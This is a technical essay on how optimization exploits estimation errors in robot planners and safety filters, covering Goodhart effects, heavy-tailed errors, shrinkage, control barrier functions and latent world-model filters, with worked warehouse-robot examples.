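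In many real planners, the options share some errors but not others. *Neural MP* (2024) describes a neural network that plans motions for a robot arm. In one test, the system sampled 100 trajectories, checked each against a single point cloud (a set of measured points on the surrounding surfaces), and chose from the 25% that appeared free of collisions. If the sensor places the whole scene two centimetres too far away, every trajectory shares that error, and sampling more of them does not make it larger. But different trajectories pass close to different points, and the errors in individual points may be independent. The risk depends on how many independent errors affect the options. A hundred shortcuts past ten separately misjudged obstacles carry a risk of 21%, compared with 90% if each shortcut had its own independent error.

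When the planner ranks routes by estimated margin, the error shared by all routes does not affect the ranking. If half of the error variance is shared, the gap for the best of 100 routes falls from 0.56 m to 0.30 m. The shared error still shifts every route's estimated margin, typically by about 0.35 m on any one trip. It is equally likely to make the routes look safer or less safe than they are, because the planner has not selected for it.

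A robot can also turn one shared error into many independent ones by repeating its estimate. Suppose it waits at an unsafe shortcut and makes ten estimates a second. If the noise is independent in each image, ten seconds give it a hundred chances to misjudge the shortcut as safe, and the risk is back to 90%. If each error lasts for about a second, it gets about ten chances and the risk is 21%. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023), which concerns robots moving among people, similarly requires the collision probability for a whole planned trajectory to account for correlation over time.

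Fresh noise is a danger only if the software treats each reading as a new attempt. The average of ten independent readings has an error spread of 0.16 m, so the probability that the average is off by 1.0 m is less than one in a billion. If the software uses the same ten readings one at a time, the robot has a 21% chance of getting through.

### How the tails decide the limit

Normal errors have light tails, so very large errors are far rarer than large ones. With a spread of 0.5 m, an error above 3 m is about 30,000 times rarer than one above 2 m. If the planner sets a very high bar, a route that is truly a metre better is therefore much more likely to clear it, and the planner keeps finding better routes as it raises the bar.

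With a heavy tail, a truly better route has almost no advantage when the bar is very high. If the probability of an error falls with the cube of its size, an error above 21 m is only 14% less likely than one above 20 m. Most routes that clear a very high bar do so because of one enormous error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a version of each case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They mainly study training language models on imperfect rewards, but two of their theorems apply to any proxy U = V + X, where V is the true value and X the error. They calculate what happens to the average V among options with U above a threshold t as t goes to infinity. They suggest that this could model an agent that acts at random among acceptable actions, which is close to a planner behind a safety filter.

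Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. It assumes that X is subexponential, which roughly means that when the sum of two independent errors is huge, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. It also assumes that V has a finite average and a lighter tail than X, light enough that for large t, X is more than t times as likely as V to exceed t. Under these conditions, as selection becomes more extreme, the average V of the selected options tends to the average V of all options, which is what choosing at random would give.

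Theorem 6 covers light-tailed errors for which the probability of an error above t + 1, divided by the probability of one above t, tends to zero as t grows. Normal errors are an example. If V also has a finite average but no upper limit, the average V of the selected options grows without bound as selection becomes stronger.

Both theorems assume that X and V are independent, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. Replacing independence with the requirement that the error average zero at every value of V is not enough. In their counterexample, V is normal with a spread of 1, and the error is normal with a spread of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1 and exactly zero otherwise. The errors are light-tailed and unbiased, yet the average V of the selected options tends to zero, the same as for all options. Extremely high scores come almost entirely from mediocre options with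 large errors, because the good options have no errors to raise their scores.

A robot's true margin has an upper limit because a corridor has a finite width. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) examine a similarly bounded goal, spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponentially distributed errors, the goal improves as selection gets stricter and then levels off, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. With power-law errors, whose tails are much heavier, the goal improves at first but then falls back to the average of an unselected option, which they call a strong Goodhart's law.

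For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest that it may be counterproductive to select a top fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1%, which is roughly what a planner does when it takes the best of 100 routes, would require a correlation of 0.99995. They also construct a worse case in which the error depends on the goal. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal is worst, so selection can push the goal towards minus infinity.

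Real planners compare a finite number of options, so a decline that began only at the billionth would not matter. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulates choosing the best of up to 512 options, with a bounded goal in the main tests. With normal errors, more options never made the choice worse. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, the benefit levelled off. The simulations also used errors from Student's t-distributions, whose tails are heavier when they have fewer degrees of freedom. With six or fewer degrees of freedom, the choice got worse beyond some number of options at all six levels of correlation between proxy and goal. A higher correlation delayed and reduced the decline but did not prevent it, so engineers cannot rule out a heavy tail just because their estimates are usually good.

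A decline can even occur with normal distributions if some options have noisier estimates than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example. Five actions are worth $10 each, and their estimates have $2 of noise. Five others lose $20 each, and their estimates have $100 of noise. The action with the highest estimate is likely to be one of the five that lose money.

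*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out when this begins to matter, for the case of choosing the highest-scored of n answers to a problem. Let the scores of correct answers have mean μc and spread σc, and those of wrong answers mean μw and spread σw. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones have the wider spread, a larger n first helps and then hurts. The turning point is roughly

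n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)].

Suppose safe routes in a bright aisle have estimated margins of 1.0 m on average with a spread of 0.3 m, and unsafe routes in a dim aisle have estimated margins of −0.5 m on average with a spread of 0.8 m. The formula predicts that the highest estimates in the two aisles will be equal, on average, at n* ≈ 90 routes in each. But its approximation is accurate only for very large n, and the actual number is between 400 and 500. The highest estimate overall usually comes from the bright aisle below that number and from the dim aisle well above it. *Whether or Where?* found that errors of unequal size could make the best of N worse than a random choice. In one such case, the proxy's ranking accuracy was still about 83%.

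The tail also determines how fast the winning score can rise with n. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers scores whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to a scale factor. Its bound on the best of n scores grows like (log n)^(1/θ). Normal scores have θ = 2, which gives the square root of log n again. With θ = ½ the bound grows like (log n)², which is still slow, and the paper concludes that choosing the best of n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart for such scores. This conclusion is compatible with Theorem 5, because the bound limits how high the winning score can be, while the theorem concerns how much of a very high score is real.

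### Missed detections

The noise in a camera's distance estimate often comes from many small causes, such as vibration and limited image resolution, and a normal distribution may describe it well. A missed detection is a different kind of error. If the software fails to detect a trolley, it computes the distance to the wall behind it, and the error may be several metres.

Suppose that, for each of the hundred unsafe shortcuts, the software has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of missing the obstacle and computing a margin of 5 m. With the 1.25 m buffer, the chance that at least one unsafe shortcut gets through rises from 2.3% with ordinary noise alone to about 12%. A 2 m buffer removes nearly all the risk from ordinary noise, but the total risk is still 9.5%. A buffer large enough to reject the shortcuts with missed obstacles would also rule out almost every route the robot could take.

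A camera with a limited range has bounded errors, so theorems about infinitely high thresholds don't apply to it exactly. Kwa and colleagues count a bounded error as effectively heavy-tailed if it can be large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over the error's range. Missed detections may meet both conditions.

Some planners handle detection separately from distance. In *Probabilistic Trajectory Planning for Static and Interaction-aware Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2023), the planner receives a list of static obstacles, each with a probability that it exists, and searches for a path that keeps the collision probabilities low. This helps when the camera is unsure whether it has detected a trolley, but it cannot help when the trolley is missing from the list.

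*Towards Integrated Perception and Motion Planning with Distributionally Robust Risk Constraints* (Renganathan and Shames, 2020) criticizes planners that ignore perception errors or assume without good reason that the errors are normally distributed. Its planner applies the collision limit under the worst distribution in a set defined by moments such as the mean and variance. This protects against unfamiliar tails but can require much larger buffers. If engineers know only that an error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m, Cantelli's inequality allows errors of two standard deviations or more up to 20% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a normal distribution. To limit the risk from a single unsafe shortcut to 2.3%, they would need a buffer of 2.8 m instead of 0.5 m.

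Measuring the tail would allow a smaller buffer. Maier and colleagues argue that this is impossible for general-purpose AI because nobody can write down the true goal and compare the proxy with it. A robot's engineers are in a better position because they can measure the true distance with a laser, but they need a great many images. If they check 3,000 independent images and find no missed detection, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about one in a thousand, which is the rate that produced the 9.5%.

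### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler propose applying a Bayesian correction to every estimate before ranking the options. With normal distributions, this means multiplying each route's estimated advantage by τ² / (τ² + σ²), which is 0.8 for the robot. The route with the highest estimate out of 100 has an estimated advantage of 2.80 m, which shrinks to 2.24 m and then equals its expected true advantage. The factor does not depend on N, so the engineers don't need to know how many routes the planner compared.

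If every estimate is equally noisy, shrinkage makes the winner's estimate more realistic without changing the ranking. When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can change which option is chosen. A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post about the remedy, describes ten boxes of gold coins with noisy labels. One label is 50 and almost exact. The other nine are much noisier, and the highest is 60. Those nine boxes all held 45 coins, so the box labeled 50 was the better choice.

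The same reasoning gives a safety filter the probability that a route is unsafe. Suppose the average true margin is zero. Given an estimated margin of M, the true margin has an expected value of 0.8M and a spread of 0.45 m. If the filter accepts only routes with M of at least 1.12 m, each accepted route has at most a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, however many routes the planner tried.

All of this requires the right prior, and Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the probability distributions should come from. One answer is to estimate them from the options themselves. If the estimated margins of many routes have a variance of 1.25, and calibration shows that errors account for 0.25 of it, the true margins account for the remaining 1.

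*SAGE* (2026) applies this method to repeated tests of the prompts (instructions) given to an AI system. The experimenters promoted a series of winning prompts, which together appeared to bring a gain of 29.4%. The noise in the tests was larger than the estimated spread of the true effects, so the correction moved each winner's observed gain more than halfway towards the average. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports simulations and tests at Meta in which a shrinkage method reduced bias more than existing methods, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong.

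As Arbital warns, a wide search will still tend to find any large flaw in the prior or the variance estimates. Suppose the filter that requires 1.12 m is used in a cluttered storeroom, where every shortcut has a true margin of −0.5 m. The probability that it accepts at least one of these unsafe shortcuts is about 6% if the planner tries a hundred and 45% if it tries a thousand. Shrinkage also does little to correct missed detections, because multiplying a false margin of 5 m by 0.8 still leaves 4 m.

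### A second sensor and fewer tries

Engineers can avoid needing a prior by choosing a route with one sensor and measuring it with another. Suppose a planner uses camera estimates to pick the best of 100 routes, and a laser then measures that route. If the laser's errors are independent of the camera's, the planner has not selected for them, and the laser's reading will be right on average.

The check can also protect the filter. Suppose the laser is as noisy as the camera, and the robot takes the long way round as soon as the laser rejects a shortcut. With a hundred unsafe shortcuts, the probability of taking one falls from 90% to 2.0%. If the planner instead proposes another shortcut after each rejection, it selects on the noise of both sensors, and the probability is 5% with a hundred shortcuts and 40% with a thousand.

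A second estimate with independent noise can still overstate the gain if it is biased. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies policies that use a predictive model to assign treatments or services to people. Researchers often estimate the benefit of such a policy with a model too. Some train one model to choose the policy and another, on separate data, to evaluate it. Bastani and colleagues prove that the second model's estimates can still include arbitrarily large false gains, because models that are too simple, or constrained to avoid overfitting, can have systematic errors that the chosen policy exploits.

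They tested a common evaluation method on simulated data about matching refugees to cities, built so that no policy could do better than random assignment. The method still estimated employment gains of about 60%. This does not prove that real matching programmes fail, and a team whose method they criticized has since established gains using estimates that do not rely on a model. The delivery robot could have a similar problem if engineers replaced its laser with a second camera and trained both cameras' software on the same images. Both cameras might then miss the same glass door, and the second would confirm the first one's mistake.

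Correcting an estimate is also a separate task from choosing the best option. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared corrections for experiments in which a company adopts the best-performing option. Cross-fitting, which uses separate data to choose an option and to value it, was the best method for reducing bias when the options were similar, but the uncorrected estimate did best when they were very different. The uncorrected estimates were also the best guide to which option to pick, because they used all the data to compare the options. Corrections can also make an estimate more variable, and a filter with a threshold is sensitive to that variability.

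Engineers can also limit how many times the planner may try. With a 2.3% chance of error per attempt, two attempts keep the total risk below 5%. Each repeated reading of the same shortcut has to count as an attempt, unless the software averages the readings. The count also has to carry over when the planner restarts, or a robot that replans every few seconds will have no limit.

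## Checking whether the estimator is used outside its calibrated conditions

When the planner tried more shortcuts, the filter needed a larger buffer, because a normal distribution puts no upper limit on the error. If the error cannot exceed 0.6 m, however, a fixed 0.6 m buffer is enough for any number of shortcuts.

Control theorists have proved a version of this for systems in motion. The proof assumes a limit on the estimator's error that holds everywhere the system might go, but engineers can measure that error in only some of those places.

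### A buffer that works for any planner

A control barrier function is a safety function h combined with a limit on how fast the margin may shrink. In every safe state x, some control u must satisfy

ḣ(x, u) > −α(h(x)),

where ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A large margin may shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero not at all. The filter computes the control closest to the planner's that respects this limit.

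For the delivery robot, the margin h is again the distance to the trolley minus the stopping distance. We use α(h) = 4h as an illustration. At a steady 1.6 m/s, the margin shrinks by 1.6 m every second, so the filter lets the robot hold its speed until the margin is down to 0.4 m. At a margin of 0.2 m, the margin can shrink by at most 0.8 m/s, so a robot still moving at 1.6 m/s has to brake at half strength. Full braking stops the margin from shrinking, because the distance to the trolley and the stopping distance then fall at the same rate.

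All of this uses the true state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extended the condition to estimates. They consider systems in which ḣ has two parts: L_f h(x), the change that would happen without any control, and L_g h(x)u, the change that the control adds. A sensor gives a reading y, the software computes x̂ = x + e from it, and ε(y) is an upper limit on the size of e for that reading. The filter then enforces

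L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u − ε(y)(A + B + C‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

A, B and C are Lipschitz constants, the most that L_f h, α(h) and L_g h, respectively, can change per unit change in the state.

Their Theorem 2 assumes that ε(y) is a valid bound for every reading that can occur in the safe set, and that some control always satisfies the condition with a margin. Under these assumptions, any controller that meets the condition and whose commands don't jump suddenly keeps the true state in the safe set.

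To prove this, let c(x, u) = ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)), which must be zero or more at the true state. The filter can compute c only at the estimate, but the true state is at most ε(y) away, so c can be lower there by at most ε(y)(A + B + C‖u‖). The filter has already subtracted that amount, so c is zero or more at the true state too.

If the robot's speed measurement is exact, an error in distance changes only the α(h) term, so A and C are zero and B is 4. The condition becomes ḣ ≥ −4(h(x̂) − ε). With ε = 0.6 m, the robot starts to brake at an estimated margin of 1.0 m instead of 0.4 m. If the camera software overstates the distance by the full 0.6 m, the true margin at that moment is 0.4 m, which is where a robot with exact measurements would start to brake. If the software is accurate, the robot brakes 0.6 m earlier than necessary.

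The term C‖u‖ matters when the effect of a control depends on the state. For example, turning the wheels changes the margin differently when the robot is beside an obstacle than when it is in front of one. An error in the robot's estimated position therefore causes an error in the predicted effect of a turn. A sharper turn makes this second error larger, so it needs a larger buffer.

Theorem 2 does not depend on how the planner chose its proposals. A planner that scores a million routes may well find the largest possible error in a route's favor, but the buffer already allows for an error of that size. The safety gap is therefore bounded under any amount of optimization, as long as the premises hold.

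A large ε can leave the filter with no control that meets the condition. Dean and colleagues derive how much error is tolerable at each state. More error is tolerable where the control strongly affects the margin, or where the margin is ample without any control. Engineers often avoid the problem by letting the filter violate the condition with a large penalty in its optimization, but the theorem then no longer guarantees safety.

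Dean and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated Segway with a camera and an estimator trained on 800 labelled images. They set the error limit, ε, to 0.2. The Segway left the safe set with a standard filter but stayed inside with theirs, although the error briefly reached 0.201. A small breach of the limit need not cause a failure, because the buffer covers the worst combination of errors and slopes.

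### Where the error limit comes from

Theorem 2 requires a limit on the error of each individual reading, but as Dean and colleagues point out, machine-learning theory mostly deals with average error. An estimator with an average error of 5 cm can still be off by 3 m at one glass wall.

To connect the limit to training data, they use a simplified model in which the error at state x is at most

Lγ + σ/√n,

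where n is the number of training examples from states within a distance γ of x. The constant L depends on how smoothly the readings vary with the state, and σ on the noise in the training labels. Suppose L is 1, γ is 0.2 m and σ is 0.4 m. With 16 examples nearby the limit is 0.3 m, and with one it is 0.6 m. With none, the formula gives no limit at all, so the calibrated region ends where the data do.

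Even this limit is weaker than the theorem requires. Dean and colleagues derive it for one kind of estimator, where it holds with high probability for any one fixed reading. They say that extending it to all readings at once is not trivial. This matters for a planner that searches hundreds of routes, because even a 1% chance of failure per reading adds up.

The Lipschitz constants are estimates too. For the Segway, the experimenters computed slopes between neighbouring grid points and took the largest, which is too low if the function is steeper anywhere between those points.

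The theorem also assumes that each reading could have come from only one state. A clean glass wall breaks this assumption. A chair 5 m away looks nearly the same to the camera whether or not there is glass 2 m away. The nearest obstacle is at 2 m in one case and 5 m in the other, but the software computes one number for both, so it is wrong by at least 1.5 m in one of them. More training images can't reduce this error, because the image doesn't show whether the glass is there.

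Finally, the limit has to cover falsified readings and errors that the controller's own movements cause, and a limit measured in a quiet test hall covers neither.

### Two ways to leave the calibrated region

Manheim and Garrabrant's two forms of extremal Goodhart correspond to two kinds of estimator failure, and optimization affects them differently.

One reason an estimator can fail outside its calibrated conditions is that its model is too simple. Suppose engineers calibrated a robot's camera software at distances of one to five metres, and it overstates a distance d by 0.02(d − 3)² metres. Within the calibrated range the error is at most 8 cm, small enough to be mistaken for noise. At 2 m/s the robot needs 5 m to stop, so it relies on estimates at the edge of that range. If the planner gives more weight to speed and the robot moves at 3 m/s, it needs 11.25 m to stop, and the error at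 that distance is 1.4 m. At 4 m/s it needs 20 m, and the error is 5.8 m. The gap between estimated and true distance therefore widens as the planner gives more weight to speed. A few measurements at 10 m would show that the error grows outside the calibrated range.

The other is a change of regime, as at the glass wall, where the error jumps to 3 m instead of growing steadily. Once the robot is in the lobby, driving faster doesn't make this error larger, but comparing more routes can, because the route with the largest estimated margin will tend to lead to the glass wall with the deepest room behind it. The size of the building limits how large the error can get.

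Real shifts often combine new kinds of input with values outside the calibrated range. In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) tested a standard control barrier filter on a simulated small race car with a laser scanner. A neural network, trained on circles with a radius of 0.1 to 0.5 m, estimated the distance and direction of a single obstacle. With circles, the car reached its goal in all 1,000 runs. When they replaced the circles with squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2.0 m, the car collided in 18% of 1,000 runs. The new obstacles differed in both shape and size, so the result does not show how much each change contributed to the collisions.

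They also simulated a four-legged robot with a camera and a network trained on clear scenes with a sphere. In clear scenes, the robot hit the sphere in 2% of runs. In fog, with a cube in place of the sphere, it collided in 97 of 100 runs. The controller was designed to steer towards the obstacle, so the robot depended on the filter in every run. The 97% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often an ordinary robot would crash in fog.

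These errors are extremal by the three questions used earlier, since nobody chose them and they would presumably also appear in readings from a stationary robot at the same spot. But the experimenters imposed the new conditions, and the same simple controller steered each robot throughout. The results therefore show how large the gap can be outside the calibrated region, but not that a planner would steer a robot there if the experimenters hadn't imposed those conditions.

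Some planners will probably choose routes that take the estimator outside its calibrated conditions, because ranking routes by estimated margin favours overestimates, and errors are often largest where the network has had no training. If a warehouse contains a dozen familiar obstacles and one star-shaped display stand whose distance the network badly overstates, a planner that searches widely enough to consider the route past the stand may well rank it first.

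### Models that predict safety where there is none

Many recent filters use the latent state z of a world model instead of an estimated distance. This z is the list of numbers that serves as x̂. The filters also use the model's predictions of how z will change after each action. Researchers call these predictions imagination and use them to train a filter without crashing a real robot.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe how this can go wrong. The filter learns a safety value V(z), which measures how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as safely as it can from now on. Apart from a discount factor used in training, the value satisfies

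V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) },

where ℓ(z) is negative if z is a failure, and z′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a. A negative V means that failure is unavoidable.

The maximum in this formula makes training search for the action with the best predicted outcome at every imagined step, so it can select an action that the model wrongly predicts to be safe. This repeats the optimizer's curse each time, with the model's errors in place of camera noise. Seo and colleagues give the example of a simulated car whose world model had no training data from inside one dangerous region. When the imagined car drove into the region, the model predicted that it would reappear somewhere safe. A filter trained on such predictions learns to treat driving into the region as a way to escape.

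In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed 41% of the time without a filter and 30% of the time with an ordinary latent filter. The ordinary filter often overestimated the safety of unfamiliar actions and then proposed those actions as its fallback.

Unlike in the cases of the race car and the robot in the fog, an optimizer can select for the errors here. Training for longer, or over more candidate actions, would give it more chances to find them. Seo and colleagues did not vary the amount of search, so how quickly the errors accumulate is unknown. Each overestimate is limited in size because V can never exceed the highest value of ℓ, but the number of dangerous states with a positive V could keep growing.

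### Hazards that the camera does not show

A world model can also fail in familiar situations if its observations leave out the hazard. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies this with a real robot arm. In one task, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. A filter that used an ordinary camera and an infrared camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials. A filter trained and run with only the ordinary camera failed to lift it in 17 of 20 trials.

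Kim and colleagues also measured how much each camera reveals about overheating. They trained a simple classifier on the encoded images and estimated that the ordinary camera's images remove about 22% of the uncertainty about the safety label, while the infrared camera's remove 80%. With the ordinary camera, the classifier was 87% accurate, which an engineer might have accepted. But most images were labeled safe, and averaging its accuracy on safe images with its accuracy on unsafe ones gives only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

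In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill once it happened but could not show whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the arm's finger made this mistake once.

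A harder search makes such losses worse only if the planner's choice is related to what the camera misses. Suppose half the bottles are full, and full and empty ones look identical. A planner that works only from the images can't favour either kind, so on average half the bottles it picks will be full, however many it compares.

The camera doesn't show the glass wall, so routes that run into it look short and open. A planner built to pick short, open routes will choose them more often the more routes it compares. To predict whether the gap will grow, engineers therefore need to ask whether the missing information would have made the options the planner ranks highest look worse.

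### Safe and unsafe states with the same representation

Sometimes a hazard is visible in the camera image but missing from the latent state z. A world model's encoder, which turns images into z, is trained to make the next latent state predictable, and it can do this well while ignoring a small obstacle. A safe state and an unsafe one may then have the same z, and any filter that uses only z will treat them the same way.

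In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (November 2026) measure how many safe actions a filter has to refuse because of this. They sort recorded actions into cells, each containing similar latent states and similar actions. They define the overlap as the share of safe actions that are in a cell with at least one unsafe action. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded unsafe actions has to refuse every cell that contains one, including any safe actions in it. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions such a filter can refuse.

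Researchers tested the idea in a simulated maze where a planner steers a ball to a goal. A block sits at a random place in the maze and appears only in the camera images. In the planner's own world model, the overlap was 96 to 97%. A trained classifier that reads the exact latent state can do better than one decision per cell, but it can't separate states that the encoder has merged. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The classifier made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116.

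This filter nevertheless met its statistical guarantee. Mootz and colleagues had set its threshold by conformal calibration, which uses the scores of held-out unsafe actions to limit the chance of accepting a new unsafe action. They chose a limit of 2%, and the filter accepted 1.8% of the unsafe actions in the test data. Most of the unsafe actions in that data involved the walls, which the latent state does represent. The filter accepted 15.3% of the actions that were unsafe only because of the block.

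The 2% limit applies to unsafe actions drawn the same way as the calibration data, which came from random movements. A planner that often squeezes past blocks would propose a different mix of unsafe actions, and the share the filter accepts would rise from 2% towards 15%. If the planner learned to propose actions like those in the 116 accepted pairs, the filter would stop none of them. Mootz and colleagues did not test how the rate changes with the planner's effort, and they list extending the guarantee to a planner's proposals as future work.

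In earlier work, Mootz and others defined a limit on how much loss of safety margin a merged representation can hide. This limit, the fibre defect D(z), is the largest drop in true margin from a chosen reference state to any other reachable state with the same z. If a filter keeps the reference state's margin at D(z) or more, every state that shares the representation is safe. The fibre defect plays the same role as the error limit in Theorem 2, and it holds for any planner. But calculating it requires the true state, and in a maze where the encoder ignores the block, the defect may be so large that the filter refuses nearly everything.

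### Buffers that grow with uncertainty

An engineer who doesn't trust a fixed error limit can vary the buffer with each reading. Yun and Azizan's filter gives each reading an uncertainty score that is meant to rise when the reading is unlike the training data. For familiar readings, Yun and Azizan divide each error by the reading's score and keep the largest ratio. In use, the filter multiplies that ratio by the current score and uses the result as ε in Dean and colleagues' condition. If the largest ratio is 0.2 m per unit of score, a score of 1 gives a buffer of 0.2 m and a score of 8 gives 1.6 m.

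They tried two scores. One is the disagreement among an ensemble of five networks trained separately for the same task. The other, SCOD, needs only one network and compares how sensitive it is around the new reading with how sensitive it was on the training data. The table gives the race car's results with the unfamiliar shapes, from 1,000 runs with each filter.

| Filter | Reached the goal | Deadlocked | Collided |
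|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Adaptive, with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Adaptive, with the ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

Both adaptive filters also prevented every collision in the fog, although 100 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The ensemble detected unfamiliar readings better than SCOD did, but its score often rose to at least ten times its usual value, which made the buffer so large that the car usually stopped and stayed where it was. SCOD's score rose to about 2.5 times its usual value on average.

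Theorem 2 does not explain the good results with SCOD. The true distance was inside SCOD's predicted interval in only 20.6% of time steps, so the error limit was wrong most of the time. Many of those errors may have been harmless, because understating the distance only makes the car drive more cautiously. The larger buffer may also have been enough to turn the car away early. Neither explanation is reassuring if the planner searches for cases in which the buffer is too small.

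The calibration also discards evidence that the estimator can make large errors when the uncertainty score is low, and a planner could exploit such errors. A few familiar readings had these errors, which made their ratios very large. When Yun and Azizan kept all the calibration readings, the car with SCOD reached its goal in only 28.3% of runs. They therefore discarded readings with unusual scores, and the rate rose to 96.1%.

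### Staying in familiar states

Seo and colleagues treat unfamiliarity as a failure. Their filter measures how much an ensemble disagrees about the result of an action, and counts the result as unsafe if the disagreement exceeds a threshold. Training therefore does not favour an action just because the model wrongly predicts a safe outcome, provided that the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the threshold.

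The filter has to check the action as well as the predicted state, because a world model often turns an unfamiliar situation into a familiar-looking prediction, like the car that reappeared somewhere safe. In the car simulation, the filter recognized 56% of unsafe states when its detector used only the predicted state, 87% when the detector used the state and action together, and 95% when it used ensemble disagreement. The threshold matters just as much. When Seo and colleagues loosened it by 0.3, the filter recognized only 43%.

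In the block task, this filter reduced failures from 30% to 20%, while the share of attempts that ended in neither success nor failure rose from 1% to 8%. A version that also counted ordinary randomness as uncertainty failed slightly less often, at 18%, but left 28% of attempts unfinished. That version completed the task safely 54% of the time, less often than the arm did without a filter.

Their calibration limits false alarms on familiar data, but not how many unfamiliar situations the filter misses. An ensemble can miss some completely because networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer. For example, in *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

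At each step, their own filter compares the latent state that the model predicted with the one that the encoder computes from the new image. It uses recent differences between the two to set a radius, searches for the lowest safety value within that radius of the next predicted state, and acts on that value. The planner's search favours errors that make a plan look better than it is, whereas the filter searches for the most dangerous state that recent errors make plausible. In the slippery zone, the differences rose at once, and the filter steered the car away in time.

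In a test with a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, Cao and Bansal fed the filters delayed images. Their filter rescued about twice as many failing attempts as the best alternative. But the buffer grows only after the model makes an error. If the encoder omits an obstacle, the predicted and computed states can agree perfectly while the robot drives into it.

The method's guarantee also allows the error to exceed the radius in some time steps, which could be the dangerous ones. With the settings used for the simulated arm, and if new trajectories resemble the calibration ones, there is at least a 95% chance that the fraction of such steps is no more than 30% plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer.

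Avoiding unfamiliar states can keep a robot from finishing its task when the whole environment has changed. When Cao and Bansal altered the timing of the arm simulation, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures but often stalled, because it classified so many states as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more attempts unfinished than it had with the original timing. They argue that stopping is the better kind of error, since a robot that has stopped can try again but can't undo breaking a vase. A filter of this kind would also keep a delivery robot from entering the lobby at night, because every route there is unfamiliar.

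### Training on safety labels

If the encoder discards information about the hazard, engineers can train it to keep that information. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in their maze. The first uses the planner's latent state unchanged, the second adds safety labels to the world model's training, and the third trains a separate encoder on safety labels alone and uses it only for the filter. They calibrated all three to accept 2% of unsafe actions.

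| | Planner's latent state | World model also trained on labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, block only | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached with the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. With the separate encoder, these rates fell to 6% and 1%. With the other two filters, at most 1% of episodes ended in contact with a wall, mainly because the filters stopped the ball so often. Adding labels to the world model's own training changed little.

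The separate encoder improved safety around the block and also refused fewer safe actions, but the comparison comes from one maze and one world model. Training an encoder only on safety labels also gives it no incentive to keep information about unlabelled hazards. If the training data contain blocks but no glass walls, the encoder may discard the faint reflections that would reveal a glass wall.

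Labels cannot supply information that the observations lack, but extra sensors can help during training. Kim and colleagues trained a world model that took only ordinary camera images as input but also had to predict the infrared images. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Because the camera images contained little information about temperature, the filter intervened earlier than the one with infrared input, and at much more variable temperatures. It had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it could not detect when lifting was necessary.

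When even that is impossible, a stricter threshold can compensate for poor predictions. Kim and colleagues calibrated the rice-pouring filters on 50 recorded spills, aiming to let through 12% of the movements that would cause a spill. To meet that target, the camera-only filter had to intervene at a predicted spill probability of 2%, compared with 24% for the filter that also used touch. Both then allowed a spill in 14% of 50 trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the camera-only filter allowed pouring in 18% of trials and the filter with touch allowed it in 60%.

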